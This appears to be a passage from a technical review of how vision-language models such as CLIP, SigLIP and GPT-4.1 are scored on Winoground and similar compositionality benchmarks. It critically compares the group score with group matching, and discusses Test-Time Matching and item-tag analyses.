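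A model's preference for one caption can make it fail an item even when the match effect is large. *Equivariant Similarity for Vision-Language Foundation Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two images differ in the number of clocks. The model FIBER scored one image 3.79 with the right caption and 3.83 with the wrong one. For the other image, the right caption scored 1.81 higher. Here 2m is 0.885 and the caption gap is 0.925, so the item narrowly fails the text score. To address this, Wang and colleagues designed a training penalty that pushes the score differences for similar pairs to be equal in both directions, which amounts to pushing both preference gaps to zero. The penalty improved results on Winoground by over 4%.

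The imbalance between text and image scores also appears on a larger test, *BiVLC* (Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues, 2024), which has 2,933 items, each with two images and two captions. People got 90.40 on the text score and 93.00 on the image score, while CLIP got 75.83 and 52.40. Open CapPa, a model trained to write captions, had similar scores on both, 57.72 and 56.19. The researchers attributed its poor results to the language bias of its text decoder, which is a caption preference. However, BiVLC does not isolate image preferences, because one image in each item is a photograph and the other is computer-generated, so a general preference for one kind of picture would lower the image score.

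Similarly, *NaturalBench* (2024) reports that models that answer in words often give the same answer whatever the image, and its paired scoring gives them no credit for that.

### Shared-content interference

The most direct measurement of image preferences on Winoground comes from Anudeep and Poddar, who tested five dual encoders. They argue that because the two captions share most of their content, a photograph closer to that content scores higher with both, an effect they call shared-content interference.

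To remove it, they use a procedure they call mean-erasure. They average the two caption vectors, subtract from each image vector the part that points along this average, rescale the image vector to length one, and compute the scores again. This doesn't change which caption each image scores higher with, because that depends only on the difference between the two caption vectors. The caption vectors have the same length, so their difference is at right angles to their average.

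After the subtraction, each image's scores for the two captions are equal and opposite, such as +0.01 and −0.01. If the model picks the right caption for both images, caption 0 has a positive score with image 0 and a negative score with image 1, so the model must also pick image 0 for caption 0. It must pick image 1 for caption 1 for the same reason. Every item that counts toward the text score now counts toward the group score too, so the new group score equals the old text score.

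| Model | Text score (and group score after erasure) | Image score | Group score | Items with a positive match effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 31.00 | 11.25 | 9.00 | 64.50 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION version | 35.00 | 11.25 | 8.25 | 66.25 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 28.25 | 10.50 | 7.25 | 65.50 |
| SigLIP-base | 33.00 | 13.00 | 10.25 | 67.25 |
| SigLIP-SO400M | 37.25 | 16.50 | 12.25 | 70.00 |

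LAION is a group that trains open versions of CLIP, and SigLIP is a dual encoder from Google.

The rise in the group score from 9 to 31 is less impressive than it looks, because erasure ties the group score to the text score and would also raise a guesser's group score, from 16.67 to 25. CLIP ViT-L/14's 28.25 is within the range that guessers get on 400 items. The last column is better evidence of ability. A guesser has a positive match effect on about half the items, while CLIP ViT-B/32 has one on 258 of 400, and a guesser would do that well only about four times in a billion. Zhu and colleagues separately got almost the same figure for SigLIP-base, 67%, because their group matching score counts exactly these items.

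Anudeep and Poddar's counts also show where CLIP ViT-B/32 loses its items:

| Size of the match effect | Items |
|---|---|
| Zero or negative | 142 |
| Positive, but 2m is no larger than either gap | 125 |
| 2m larger than the caption gap only (passes text) | 88 |
| 2m larger than the image gap only (passes image) | 9 |
| 2m larger than both gaps (passes group) | 36 |

Of the 355 items that fail the image score, 213 (60%) have a positive match effect and fail only because the image gap is larger. For the other four models the share is 62% to 64%. Removing 90% of the shared component raised the image score to 42.0, and removing the rest raised it to 64.5. So on roughly a fifth of the items, 2m is positive but less than a tenth of the image gap.

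The same procedure raised group scores on ColorSwap by 24 to 33 points, for example from 12.0 to 35.7 for CLIP ViT-B/32.

CLIP may prefer some images because they are typical. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, found that common subjects lie closer to the average image vector than unusual ones do. But they did not test Winoground, and Anudeep and Poddar's controls suggest that general typicality explains little of the image preference there. Dividing out each image's scores on a fixed bank of 4,126 captions, which should correct for images that score highly with everything, raised the group score only from 9.0 to 9.75. Erasing the average of an unrelated caption pair lowered it to 7.0, and erasing a prompt that listed the nouns in one caption lowered it to 7.25. The preference seems to depend on the particular captions in the item.

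That limits the practical use of mean-erasure, because an ordinary image search does not come with two candidate captions. Anudeep and Poddar tried using the captions that CLIP itself ranked highest for each image. With two captions the group score rose to 14.5, but with sixteen it fell to 8.75, slightly below its starting value. Mean-erasure also doesn't correct any wrong choices of caption, so CLIP ViT-B/32 still fails 69% of the items.

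### Two ways to score zero

Suppose a model gave every Winoground item the numbers in the worked example. Its image and group scores would be 0, even though it scored the right pairing higher on all 400 items. A pure bag-of-words model, which has no match effect, would also get 0 on both. Only their text scores would differ, with 100 for the first model and 0 for the second.

A group score reliably below chance therefore usually means that the model has steady preferences and that its match effect is small beside them. Such a score could also come from a mostly negative match effect, but in the five models that Anudeep and Poddar tested, the effect was positive on about two thirds of the items. A score below chance does not show that the match effect is zero. CLIP's 2022 text, image and group scores of 30.75, 10.50 and 8.00 are not far from the 25.0, 10.2 and 7.2 that the bell-curve calculation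 gives for a model that cannot tell which pairing is right and has image gaps three times as wide. But the totals of CLIP's right and wrong pairings show that it can tell them apart to some extent.

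## Does the group score hide ability that models have?

The group score does hide some ability. Zhu and colleagues argue that it systematically underestimates models, and they propose replacing it with the group matching score, which requires only that the right pairing have a higher total score than the wrong one. On Winoground, this change raises CLIP-B16 from 7.25 to 60.00 and GPT-4.1, a generative model that OpenAI released in April 2025, from 69.75 to 91.38. It also raises the score for random guessing from 16.67 to 50. After correction for chance, CLIP-B16's 60.00 becomes 20, so the signal that the group score was hiding is weak.

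### One total against another

An item with two images and two captions passes the group matching score if

s(C₀, I₀) + s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₁, I₀) + s(C₀, I₁).

With more images and captions, the total for the right pairing has to beat the total for every other one-to-one pairing.

Each side of the inequality contains each image once and each caption once, so the image and caption preferences cancel. This leaves 4m > 0, where m is the match effect. The group matching score therefore requires only that m be positive, while the group score also requires 2m to exceed both preference gaps.

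A guesser is equally likely to give either pairing the higher total, so the chance level is 1/2. With k images and k captions, each of the k! pairings is equally likely to have the highest total, so the chance level is 1/k!. For three images and three captions, that is 1/6, compared with 1/60 for the group score.

A preference for one image or caption can pull a guessing model's group score below chance, but it leaves the new score's chance level at 50. Such preferences cannot produce a result well above 50, so the new score is better for detecting whether a model has any ability to match captions to photographs.

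A model's group matching score can never be lower than its other scores. Passing the text score requires 2m to exceed the caption gap, which is never negative, so m must be positive. The same goes for the image score and the image gap. Switching to group matching can therefore only raise a model's score or leave it unchanged, so only the distance from 50 is informative.

### The paired results

Zhu and colleagues tested three dual encoders on Winoground, MMVP-VLM and ColorSwap, though not every model on every test. They also tested two generative models, GPT-4.1 and the very small open model SmolVLM-256M, and scored both with VQAScore. They chose GPT-4.1 because, when they did the work in September 2025, GPT-5 did not provide the probabilities that VQAScore needs.

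| Test | Model | Group score | Corrected for chance | Group matching score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | CLIP-B16 | 7.25 | −11.3 | 60.00 | 20.0 |
| | SmolVLM-256M | 7.25 | −11.3 | 61.75 | 23.5 |
| | SigLIP-B16 | 10.25 | −7.7 | 67.00 | 34.0 |
| | SigLIP-L16 | 13.00 | −4.4 | 69.50 | 39.0 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 69.75 | 63.7 | 91.38 | 82.8 |
| MMVP-VLM | CLIP-B16 | 5.19 | −13.8 | 72.59 | 45.2 |
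| | SmolVLM-256M | 20.00 | 4.0 | 76.30 | 52.6 |
| | SigLIP-B16 | 22.96 | 7.6 | 81.48 | 63.0 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 68.15 | 61.8 | 88.52 | 77.0 |
| ColorSwap | CLIP-B16 | 12.00 | −5.6 | 77.67 | 55.3 |
| | SmolVLM-256M | 30.00 | 16.0 | 80.00 | 60.0 |
| | SigLIP-B16 | 30.33 | 16.4 | 88.00 | 76.0 |
| | SigLIP-L16 | 37.00 | 24.4 | 91.33 | 82.7 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 91.08 | 89.3 | 97.42 | 94.8 |

On Winoground's 400 items, random guessing would give a group matching score between 45.1 and 54.9 about 95% of the time. It would do as well as CLIP-B16, the weakest result in the table, only about once in 25,000 times. So Zhu and colleagues are right that a model with a group score of 7.25 can still produce scores that carry information about the right pairing.

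The corrected figures also show how much of that information there is. On Winoground, CLIP-B16 gets a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect score, and SigLIP-B16 gets a third of the way. Both get considerably further on MMVP-VLM and ColorSwap. GPT-4.1 is well ahead of the dual encoders on Winoground under both rules, with a corrected lead over SigLIP-B16 of 71 points under the group score and 49 under group matching.

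### What counts as a pass

Take the captions "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug", and suppose a model gives these scores:

| | Mug in some grass | Some grass in a mug |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a mug in grass | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Photograph of grass in a mug | 0.30 | 0.29 |

The model picks the caption "mug in some grass" for both photographs and the photograph of a mug in grass for both captions, so it fails the text, image and group scores. But its scores for the right pairing add up to 0.65 and those for the wrong pairing to 0.63, so the item passes group matching. The model scores "mug in some grass" higher than the other caption for both photographs, but by a smaller margin for the photograph of grass in a mug, where that caption is wrong.

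Items like this make up 48% of the items on which Anudeep and Poddar found a positive match effect for CLIP ViT-B/32. The model gets credit for them because the rule uses the fact that each photograph in the test has exactly one caption and each caption exactly one photograph. A firm choice on one photograph therefore settles the other by elimination, even if the model would have got that one wrong.

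The same 400 items can lead to very different conclusions about a model, depending on how they are scored. After correction for chance, CLIP ViT-B/32 gets −9.2 under the group score, 8.0 under the text score and 29.0 under group matching.

Zhu and colleagues make a fair case that elimination belongs in the test. The abstract by Thrush and colleagues describes the goal as matching two images with two captions, and a person given all four would use elimination. *Making AI smarter without more training data* (Danelski, 2026), a news article from the University of California, Riverside, where Zhu works, reports Zhu's view that isolated pairwise comparisons impose extra constraints, which can obscure the best overall matching. Zhu adds that the problem is sometimes how people use a model rather than the model itself.

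But few people use these models to match two photographs with two captions. An image search compares one caption with a large collection of photographs, and a photograph that scores highly with every caption will spoil the results however strong the match effect is. For that use, the group score's extra conditions penalise a real fault. Whether the group score "underestimates" a model depends on whether ability means having some sensitivity to the right pairing or getting the right answer. Zhu and colleagues have shown hidden sensitivity, but they have not shown that the dual encoders' answers were right.

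### GPT-4.1 and the human score

Zhu and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's 91.38 as the first result to surpass estimated human performance on Winoground, which they put at 85.5. But the two numbers were scored under different rules. The 85.5 is a group score from crowdworkers who judged each image-caption pair separately. GPT-4.1's group score is 69.75, 15.75 points below people.

The published human scores also let us calculate a minimum for people's group matching score. People passed the text score on 358 items, the image score on 354 and both on 342, so they passed at least one of the two on 358 + 354 − 342 = 370 items. Each of those items has a positive match effect, so people's group matching score is at least 92.50. The magnifying-glass item fails all three of the old scores but passes group matching, because the workers judged its second caption correctly and that is enough. This raises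 the minimum to 371 items, or 92.75.

So GPT-4.1 came very close to people on a like-for-like comparison but did not surpass them. It scored about five or six items below the lower bound on the human score, and the true human score may be higher.

The same problem affects the claim that SigLIP-B16's score of 67.00 surpasses all earlier results on Winoground. Zhu and colleagues cite GPT-4V's forced-choice group score of 58.75 as the earlier record. Corrected for chance, GPT-4V scores 56.0 and SigLIP-B16 scores 34.0.

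### The overfitting step

Zhu and colleagues do not rely only on the new rule. They also argue that a model can convert a pass under group matching into a pass under the old group score, by a procedure they call SimpleMatch:

1. For each item, find the pairing with the higher total.
2. Fine-tune the model on that pairing as if it were correct, until the model overfits, meaning that it reproduces the pairing it trained on.

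If the chosen pairing is right, both right combinations score above both wrong ones after training, and the item passes the group score. If the chosen pairing is wrong, training reinforces the error and the item fails. The group score after training therefore equals the group matching score before it, so Zhu and colleagues report the matching score for their methods and leave out the conversion. The 91.38 is the matching score of GPT-4.1 as OpenAI supplies it.

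The conversion needs no training. Subtracting the image preferences and caption preferences from an item's four scores leaves m for each right combination and −m for each wrong one. The group score computed from those numbers also equals the group matching score. So overfitting stores the model's best guess in its weights but adds no information beyond the sign of m.

Zhu and colleagues note that SimpleMatch raises a random guesser's expected group score from 1/6 to 1/2, and they take this as a sign that the group score imposes unnecessary constraints. It is at least as good a reason not to attribute the rise from 10.25 to 67.00 to hidden ability, since a model with no ability would be expected to gain 33 points.

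### Test-Time Matching

SimpleMatch leaves the model's choice of pairing unchanged. The main algorithm in the paper, Test-Time Matching, tries to improve it by having the model learn from the items it is most confident about. Each round has five steps:

1. The current model picks the pairing with the highest total for every item in the test.
2. The algorithm computes a margin for each item, which is the total for the chosen pairing minus the total for the runner-up. With two images and two captions, this is four times the size of the match effect.
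3. It keeps the items whose margin reaches a threshold, and treats the chosen pairings as if they were correct.
4. It fine-tunes the model on those items.
5. It lowers the threshold and starts again with the fine-tuned model.

The dual encoders go through ten rounds and SmolVLM through three. The starting threshold usually lets in 15% to 30% of the items, and the last one lets in more than 90%.

This works only if pairings with larger margins are more likely to be correct. As the threshold rises, fewer items qualify, but a larger share of the chosen pairings is correct. Lowering the threshold over time matters because early mistakes are hard to undo. With SigLIP-B16 on Winoground, Zhu and colleagues got 72.5 by lowering the threshold over time and 70.1 by holding it constant. Raising it from zero gave 67.0, no better than the model's starting score, because the model overfitted to all its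 own guesses in the first round.

On the three grouped tests, Test-Time Matching added between 3.3 and 8.1 points to the dual encoders' group matching scores. SigLIP-B16 rose from 67.00 to 72.50 on Winoground, from 81.48 to 89.44 on MMVP-VLM and from 88.00 to 94.25 on ColorSwap. It reached 71.50 on Winoground after three rounds. SmolVLM gained 1.6 points on Winoground and a little over 5 on each of the other two tests.

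These gains are better evidence than the jump from 10.25 to 67.00, because the rule is the same before and after. They also cannot come from memorising, because a model that only memorised its own guesses would keep the same score. The net gain of 22 Winoground items must come from applying what the model learned on items it was confident about to those it doubted. In a further experiment, the algorithm used the answers to keep only correct pairings. The score then approached the human level on Winoground, so wrong guesses in the training set seem to be a large part of what holds the method back.

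### Tests where the new rule changes nothing

Zhu and colleagues anticipated the objection that their gains come from an easier metric, so they also ran Test-Time Matching where the two metrics are the same. This happens whenever an item has only one image, because the model then makes only one choice. SugarCrepe pairs one image with a right caption and a wrong one, and What's Up, a test of spatial relations, pairs one image with four captions. They used SigLIP-B16 for SugarCrepe and CLIP-B32 for What's Up. They also regrouped What's Up into items with two images and two captions, where the captions differ only in one spatial contrast, such as left and right.

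| Test | Chance level | Before | After Test-Time Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| SugarCrepe, replaced relation | 50 | 70.48 | 76.23 |
| SugarCrepe, swapped attribute | 50 | 71.47 | 77.36 |
| SugarCrepe, swapped object | 50 | 60.41 | 66.12 |
| SugarCrepe, added attribute | 50 | 83.67 | 88.95 |
| What's Up A, four captions | 25 | 30.58 | 56.8 |
| What's Up B, four captions | 25 | 30.88 | 49.94 |
| What's Up A, left or right, paired | 50 | 40.78 | 95.87 |
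| What's Up A, on or under, paired | 50 | 78.64 | 99.03 |
| What's Up B, left or right, paired | 50 | 55.88 | 82.84 |
| What's Up B, front or behind, paired | 50 | 47.06 | 66.67 |

The scores for the paired versions are group matching scores. CLIP-B32's group scores on the same four were 0, 3.88, 0 and 0.

These results answer the objection only for Test-Time Matching, which raises scores on the six one-image tests by 5 to 26 points without changing the scoring rule.

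The paired versions also show that group matching does not always find hidden ability. The percentages are consistent with about 100 items per version, so guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, and three of the four starting scores are in that range. For left and right, and for front and behind, CLIP-B32's group score of 0 hid no detectable ability. For on and under, however, the match effect was positive for 78.64% of the items.

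The score rose from 40.78 to 95.87 even though the model started with more wrong pairings than right ones. Every item in that version tests the same contrast, so a model that learns it from a few confident items will get nearly all of the rest right. If most of the confident items had been wrong, the same procedure would presumably have taught the model to swap left and right. The average comes from four runs, but all four began with the same model and the same first set of labels, so they are not independent checks on whether the score would rise or fall. Scores did improve on all four paired versions, which is some evidence that the rise was not luck.

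### Learning from the test items

Zhu and colleagues describe Test-Time Matching as working without external supervision, and the training labels do come from the model itself. But they chose the starting threshold, learning rate and schedule separately for each combination of test and model. They usually started with 15% to 30% of the items, but went outside that range where doing so improved performance, including for the paired What's Up versions. Comparing thresholds by performance requires the right answers, so some information from the answers probably reached the results. The effect looks limited on Winoground, where SigLIP-B16 improved with each of three starting thresholds.

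The tuned models are also tested on the items they trained on. Their scores show what a model can learn from 400 unlabelled items, given how they are grouped, which differs from how well it handles items it has never seen, as the crowdworkers and GPT-4.1 had to. Zhu and colleagues and Danelski both present SigLIP-B16's 89.44 on MMVP-VLM as surpassing GPT-4.1's 88.52. That lead amounts to about one item out of 135, and SigLIP-B16 had trained on the test items, unlike GPT-4.1. Before tuning, SigLIP-B16 scored 81.48.

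A further experiment removes the groups and pools all 800 Winoground photographs and all 800 captions. The algorithm then looks for the one-to-one assignment with the highest total score. SigLIP-B16 assigned 44.38% of the photographs to the right caption, and 46.78% after Test-Time Matching. The figures were 39.63% and 44.54% on MMVP-VLM, and 88.00% and 92.00% on ColorSwap.

Zhu and colleagues compare SigLIP-B16's score of 44.38 with the group score of 10.25 and conclude that matching helps even without groups. The first score counts photographs and the second counts whole items. Blind guessing over 800 captions would score almost nothing, so 44.38 is a good image retrieval result, but it is much less informative about composition. A model that always found the two captions for a photograph's item but could not tell which was right would score 50. SigLIP-B16 scored lower, and its score alone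 doesn't show how many errors were about word order and how many were about the subject of the photograph.

### Use of the metric in 2026

The paper by Zhu and colleagues appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, but other papers from that year kept the group score. *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls it the main metric because it combines choosing captions with choosing images. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026) reports a group score of 66.0 as a new record for open models on Winoground. It would not be a record if group matching scores counted, since SigLIP-B16 already had a group matching score of 67.00.

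*CompoSET* (2026), a new test of the same kind, gives 16.7 as the chance level for itself and five other tests, including Winoground, ColorSwap and What's Up. By that standard, even SigLIP-2, the successor to SigLIP, scores below chance on Winoground, at 10.8, 14.0 and 15.2 for three sizes of the model. Its scores on What's Up are between 2.1 and 4.2. Zhu and colleagues say results of this kind are misleading. Without group matching scores, a reader cannot tell how much of a low score is due to preference and how much to a missing match effect.

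*Beyond Image-Text Pairs* (2026) trains SigLIP on matching changes between images and captions, and reports the average separation between right and wrong pairs as well as the usual scores. For SigLIP-B16 on Winoground, only the text score improved, but the average separation grew. This average can rise when the match effect gets stronger, even if the preferences are still too large for an item to pass. The paper's Winoground group score for SigLIP-SO400M before the extra training is 3.75, but Anudeep and Poddar got 12.25 for a model of the same name, so scores from different papers are hard to compare even when they use the same scoring rule.

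Anudeep and Poddar come closest to adopting the new metric, but they dispute what it means. They recommend reporting it alongside the image score because the two test different properties of the same numbers. They attribute a rise in the group score to scoring if the model still chooses the same caption for each photograph. By that standard, SimpleMatch mixes two kinds of gain. In some of the items that newly pass, the model already chose the right caption for both photographs. In the rest, elimination overrules the model's wrong choice.

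## Do Winoground's items test composition and nothing else?

Winoground's items do not all test composition alone. Diwan and colleagues reviewed all 400 for *Why is Winoground Hard?* and found 171 that test composition directly. Most of the others need composition plus something else, such as spotting a tiny detail or knowing a little French, and 30 need no composition at all. But CLIP does about as badly on the 171 as on the full test, so the other items do not explain its low score. They explain somewhat more of the low scores of BLIP and BLIP2, two models with a matching head.

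### Six tags

The six tags came from 29 pages of notes that one member of the team took while reading every item closely. The same person assigned the tags, the others checked them, and the whole team discussed each disagreement until they reached a consensus. The team does not report how often they disagreed, so it is hard to know how different another team's tags would be.

| Tag | Items | Example | Why it was tagged |
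|---|---|---|---|
| Non-compositional | 30 | "shedding its leaves", "leaves its shedding" | The same words mean different things in the two captions |
| Ambiguously correct | 46 | "the person with the kids is sitting", "the person is sitting with the kids" | A caption fits both photographs, or does not quite fit either |
| Visually difficult | 38 | Which of two people has blue eyes and which has brown | The deciding detail is small, blurry or in the background |
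| Unusual image | 56 | "the orange lollipop is sad and the red lollipop is surprised" | At least one picture is unrealistic or very rare |
| Unusual text | 50 | "the brave in the face of fear" | The wording is awkward, ungrammatical or misspelled |
| Complex reasoning | 78 | Which of two cups someone filled first, judging by the steam | The solver needs common sense or world knowledge |
| No tag | 171 | "there is a mug in some grass", "there is some grass in a mug" | |

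An item can have several tags, and the 298 tags cover 228 items. Adding the 171 untagged items gives 399 rather than 400, because item 313 is missing from the published lists. Some later papers seem to have counted item 313 as untagged, since their percentages fit 172 untagged items.

The non-compositional items include compounds, such as "banana split" and "downfall", and idioms, such as "fishing for compliments". A strict bag-of-words model would fail them because the two captions in each item have the same words. But a model that has learned "banana split" as the name of a dessert can pass that item without working out how any two objects are related.

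The complex-reasoning items vary widely. One requires counting to three and eight and knowing which is odd. Another requires reading "chaud" and "froid" in a picture and knowing which means hot, and a third requires knowing that lizards are cold-blooded. Most of the unusual-text items are merely awkward, like the caption "the water rests below the sail" for a picture of a boat. Five are ungrammatical in standard English, three have unusual capitalisation and one has a spelling mistake.

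Only the non-compositional tag means that an item doesn't test composition. In the steaming-cup item, the solver has to notice the steam, infer which cup is fresher, and then still work out which cup the caption puts first. A pass would be good evidence of composition, though a failure could have several causes. Herzig, Mendelson and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Structured Representations into Pretrained Vision & Language Models Using Scene Graphs*, therefore go too far when they write that only the untagged items probe compositionality.

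The doubtful items are mainly those tagged non-compositional, ambiguous or visually difficult. Counting each item once, there are 108 of these, or 27% of the test.

### How a perfect respondent could score zero

The ambiguous items are fair to a solver who sees both photographs and both captions at once, but not to someone who has to judge each image-caption pair alone and answer yes or no, as the crowdworkers did.

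The crowdworkers failed the magnifying-glass item for this reason, and the item with the caption "the person with the kids is sitting" has the same problem. That caption is true of both photographs, so a perfect respondent accepts it for both, and the resulting ties count as failures on all three scores.

A respondent who failed all 46 ambiguous items in this way and got everything else right would have a group score of 88.50, only three points above the crowdworkers' 85.50. However, the workers' answers were averaged, which makes exact ties less likely.

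Models give graded scores, so they can rank two captions that are both true of an image. Diwan and colleagues point out that training rarely teaches this, because it rewards models for telling valid captions from invalid ones. Even so, ambiguity doesn't seem to explain CLIP's low scores, since its group score was higher on the ambiguous items (13.04) than on the whole test (9.50).

### Scores by tag

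The team tested CLIP, UNITER and LXMERT, an older model that processes image and text separately for several layers before combining them. Their prose swaps the names of the text and image scores, but their results follow the original usage. The proceedings version of *Why is Winoground Hard?* gives these scores:

| Tag | Items | CLIP text | CLIP image | CLIP group | UNITER group | LXMERT group |
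|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-compositional | 30 | 76.67 | 36.67 | 33.33 | 26.67 | 3.33 |
| Ambiguously correct | 46 | 30.43 | 15.22 | 13.04 | 8.70 | 0.00 |
| Visually difficult | 38 | 15.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5.26 | 2.63 |
| Unusual image | 56 | 25.00 | 8.93 | 5.36 | 5.36 | 1.79 |
| Unusual text | 50 | 30.00 | 16.00 | 10.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Complex reasoning | 78 | 24.36 | 7.69 | 3.85 | 3.85 | 1.28 |
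| No tag | 171 | 30.41 | 11.11 | 8.19 | 7.02 | 4.09 |

CLIP beats chance on all three scores only for the non-compositional items, which supports the original reading of Winoground. CLIP often gets an item right when the captions name different things, but it usually fails when they differ only in how the same things are related.

With only 30 items in the sample, CLIP's three scores are not equally convincing. Its text score of 23 is far above what guessing would produce. A guesser would match or beat its group score of 10 about 2% of the time, and its image score of 11 about 10% of the time. The contrast with the untagged items, where CLIP passed the group score on only 14 of 171, is much more convincing. LXMERT shows no such contrast, but it scored below chance on everything.

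CLIP shrinks each picture to 224 by 224 pixels and may lose the deciding detail, which would help explain its zeros on the visually difficult items. Lost detail can't fully explain them, because a model that guessed would fail the group test on all 38 items only about once in a thousand attempts. CLIP probably also scored one photograph higher than the other whatever the caption.

### Searching all 800 captions

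Winoground's scoring compares only the two captions and two photographs in an item. Diwan and colleagues also had the models search the whole test. They scored all 640,000 pairings of the 800 photographs and 800 captions, then checked how often the right match ranked first, in the top two, or in the top ten. Random ranking would put the right match first 0.125% of the time and in the top ten 1.25% of the time.

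| | Right caption first | In top 2 | In top 10 | Right photograph first | In top 2 | In top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 27.4 | 47.9 | 78.4 | 32.9 | 54.4 | 81.3 |
| UNITER | 16.4 | 28.7 | 55.4 | 20.1 | 31.4 | 55.3 |
| LXMERT | 3.4 | 6.9 | 15.6 | 5.9 | 10.1 | 26.5 |

LXMERT usually can't find a caption about the right subject, so its failure on Winoground is little evidence about how it handles word order. CLIP usually comes close. When the right caption was in CLIP's top two, it came first 57% of the time, not much better than chance. The other caption in the top two was not always from the same item, so this is only a rough sign that CLIP finds the right subject but has trouble with word order.

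CLIP and UNITER have similar Winoground scores, so Diwan and colleagues were surprised by the gap between them here. They suggest that CLIP copes better with odd pictures and captions because it trained on 400 million images, against 4.2 million for UNITER and about 180,000 for LXMERT. Model size doesn't explain the gap, since LXMERT is the largest of the three, with 207 million parameters according to the talk slides for *Why is Winoground Hard?* But the models also differ in architecture and training method, so the training-data explanation remains a guess.

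### Training a probe on Winoground

Diwan and colleagues next tested whether the models do badly only because they have had no practice at the task and see one pair at a time. They used probes, small networks trained on another model's internal vectors to find out what information those vectors contain. UNITER and LXMERT produce a joint vector for each image-caption pair. The probe received two of these vectors side by side, one from a correct pair and one from an incorrect pair, and had to pick the correct one. They left out CLIP because it doesn't produce a joint vector.

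They trained the probes on 300 items and tested them on the other 100, eleven times with different random starting points. As a control, they trained the same probes after flipping the labels for a random half of the items, so nothing the probes learned would carry over to new items. The table gives the lowest and highest test accuracy, where chance is 50%.

| Probe | Real labels | Control |
|---|---|---|
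| LXMERT, text | 49.0–54.5 | 42.2–58.5 |
| LXMERT, image | 48.5–51.8 | 48.2–57.2 |
| UNITER, text | 53.5–59.5 | 44.0–54.8 |
| UNITER, image | 52.2–55.0 | 44.2–54.5 |

The probes did not clearly beat the control. UNITER's probes came closest, and its text probe stayed above 50% in all eleven runs. Diwan and colleagues take this to mean the joint vectors may not contain the needed information, but they allow that a different probe might extract it.

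The result is weak evidence either way. The probes had four layers and millions of weights, and 300 items are very few for learning a general rule about relations. The 100 test items also give only 200 distinct questions of each type, so luck alone could move the accuracy about seven points up or down.

### Paraphrasing the captions

The models may fail because the part that processes text can't tell apart two captions with the same words. To test this, Diwan and colleagues used automatic tools to generate up to 23 versions of each caption by swapping in synonyms or slang, paraphrasing the sentence, or translating it into German and back. For example, one version of "A human viewing a cat on a screen" was "a person who looks at a cat on a screen". Some versions changed the meaning, such as one that replaced the cat with a lion.

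For each item, they looked for a flat boundary in the model's vector space that separated every version of one caption from every version of the other. As a control, they split the same versions into two random groups.

| | Captions fully separated | Control |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 81.3% | 10.9% |
| UNITER | 84.7% | 19.0% |
| CLIP | 3.5% | 0% |

LXMERT and UNITER clearly register some difference between the two captions, but a boundary drawn for one item could rest on something as shallow as which noun comes first. To test for more than that, a second probe was given a caption and had to pick its paraphrase over a version of the opposite caption, on items not used in its training. Its accuracy never passed 60% for LXMERT or UNITER, where chance was 50%.

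The two versions of the paper report different results for CLIP on this second probe. The proceedings version reports over 80% accuracy and concludes that CLIP encodes the distinctions well, in a form that a linear boundary can't capture. The preprint reports accuracy about ten points above chance and concludes only that CLIP may encode some of them. Any estimate of how much CLIP's text network encodes about word order therefore depends on which version is right.

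Finally, the team used the paraphrases to rescore each caption, blending its original score with the average or maximum score of its paraphrases. They tried five blending weights and kept the one that gave the best group score.

| | Text, before → after | Image, before → after | Group, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 17.25 → 17.50 | 5.25 → 4.75 | 2.75 → 3.25 |
| UNITER | 31.75 → 31.50 | 10.50 → 12.50 | 7.25 → 8.25 |
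| CLIP | 27.50 → 27.25 | 12.00 → 12.25 | 9.50 → 9.75 |

The largest gain in group score was one point, or four items. Even that gain is inflated, because the settings were chosen on the same 400 items. One option was to ignore the paraphrases altogether, so the group score could not fall.

### Does the failure lie in joining image and text?

Diwan and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is probably in linking the differences between captions to the images, rather than in understanding the captions. The experiments fit that conclusion but don't establish it.

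The paraphrases still require composition. "A person who looks at a cat on a screen" and "a cat who looks at a person on a screen" paraphrase opposite captions but contain the same words. A model whose matching score ignores word order would do no better with them, so the last experiment cannot rule out the bag-of-words explanation for the matching score. It does make it less likely that the models failed only because of the exact wording.

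The other problem is that the study did not examine the image network. If the text network encodes who is looking at whom, the failure could come from combining the text and image information, or from an image network that never encoded that relation. The talk slides list this as an open question, and later researchers studied it directly.

Diwan and colleagues state most of these limits. They tested three models, which may not represent the rest. They tested only English, which relies heavily on word order, and note that building a Winoground in a language that relies on it less would be difficult. They caution that some of their conclusions rest on failed attempts to improve the models, and that a better method might have succeeded.

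### Later models on the same tags

Diwan and colleagues asked other researchers to report results by tag, and some have. Herzig and colleagues did so for BLIP and BLIP2. Salazar, Elliott and Kementchedjhieva (2025), in *Long Story Short*, did so for several relatives of CLIP:

- NegCLIP, which trained on captions with reordered words as wrong answers
- LongCLIP, which accepts captions about three times as long as CLIP does
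- DreamLIP, which learned from long, detailed captions from the start
- LSS, which is CLIP with further training on 1.2 million long captions

The table gives group scores and counts item 313 as untagged. The column for other tagged items was calculated by subtraction from the published figures.

| Model | Non-compositional (30) | Untagged (172) | Other tagged items (198) | All 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
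| CLIP | 36.7 | 9.3 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| NegCLIP | 26.7 | 8.7 | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| LongCLIP | 40.0 | 5.8 | 3.5 | 7.3 |
| LSS | 26.7 | 8.1 | 4.0 | 7.5 |
| DreamLIP | 33.3 | 13.4 | 5.1 | 10.8 |
| BLIP | 30.0 | 19.2 | 9.1 | 15.0 |
| BLIP2 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 11.1 | 19.0 |

All seven models did worse on the other tagged items than on the untagged ones, so the extra demands lower scores. For CLIP, the easy non-compositional items offset this, so its overall score is close to its score on the untagged items.

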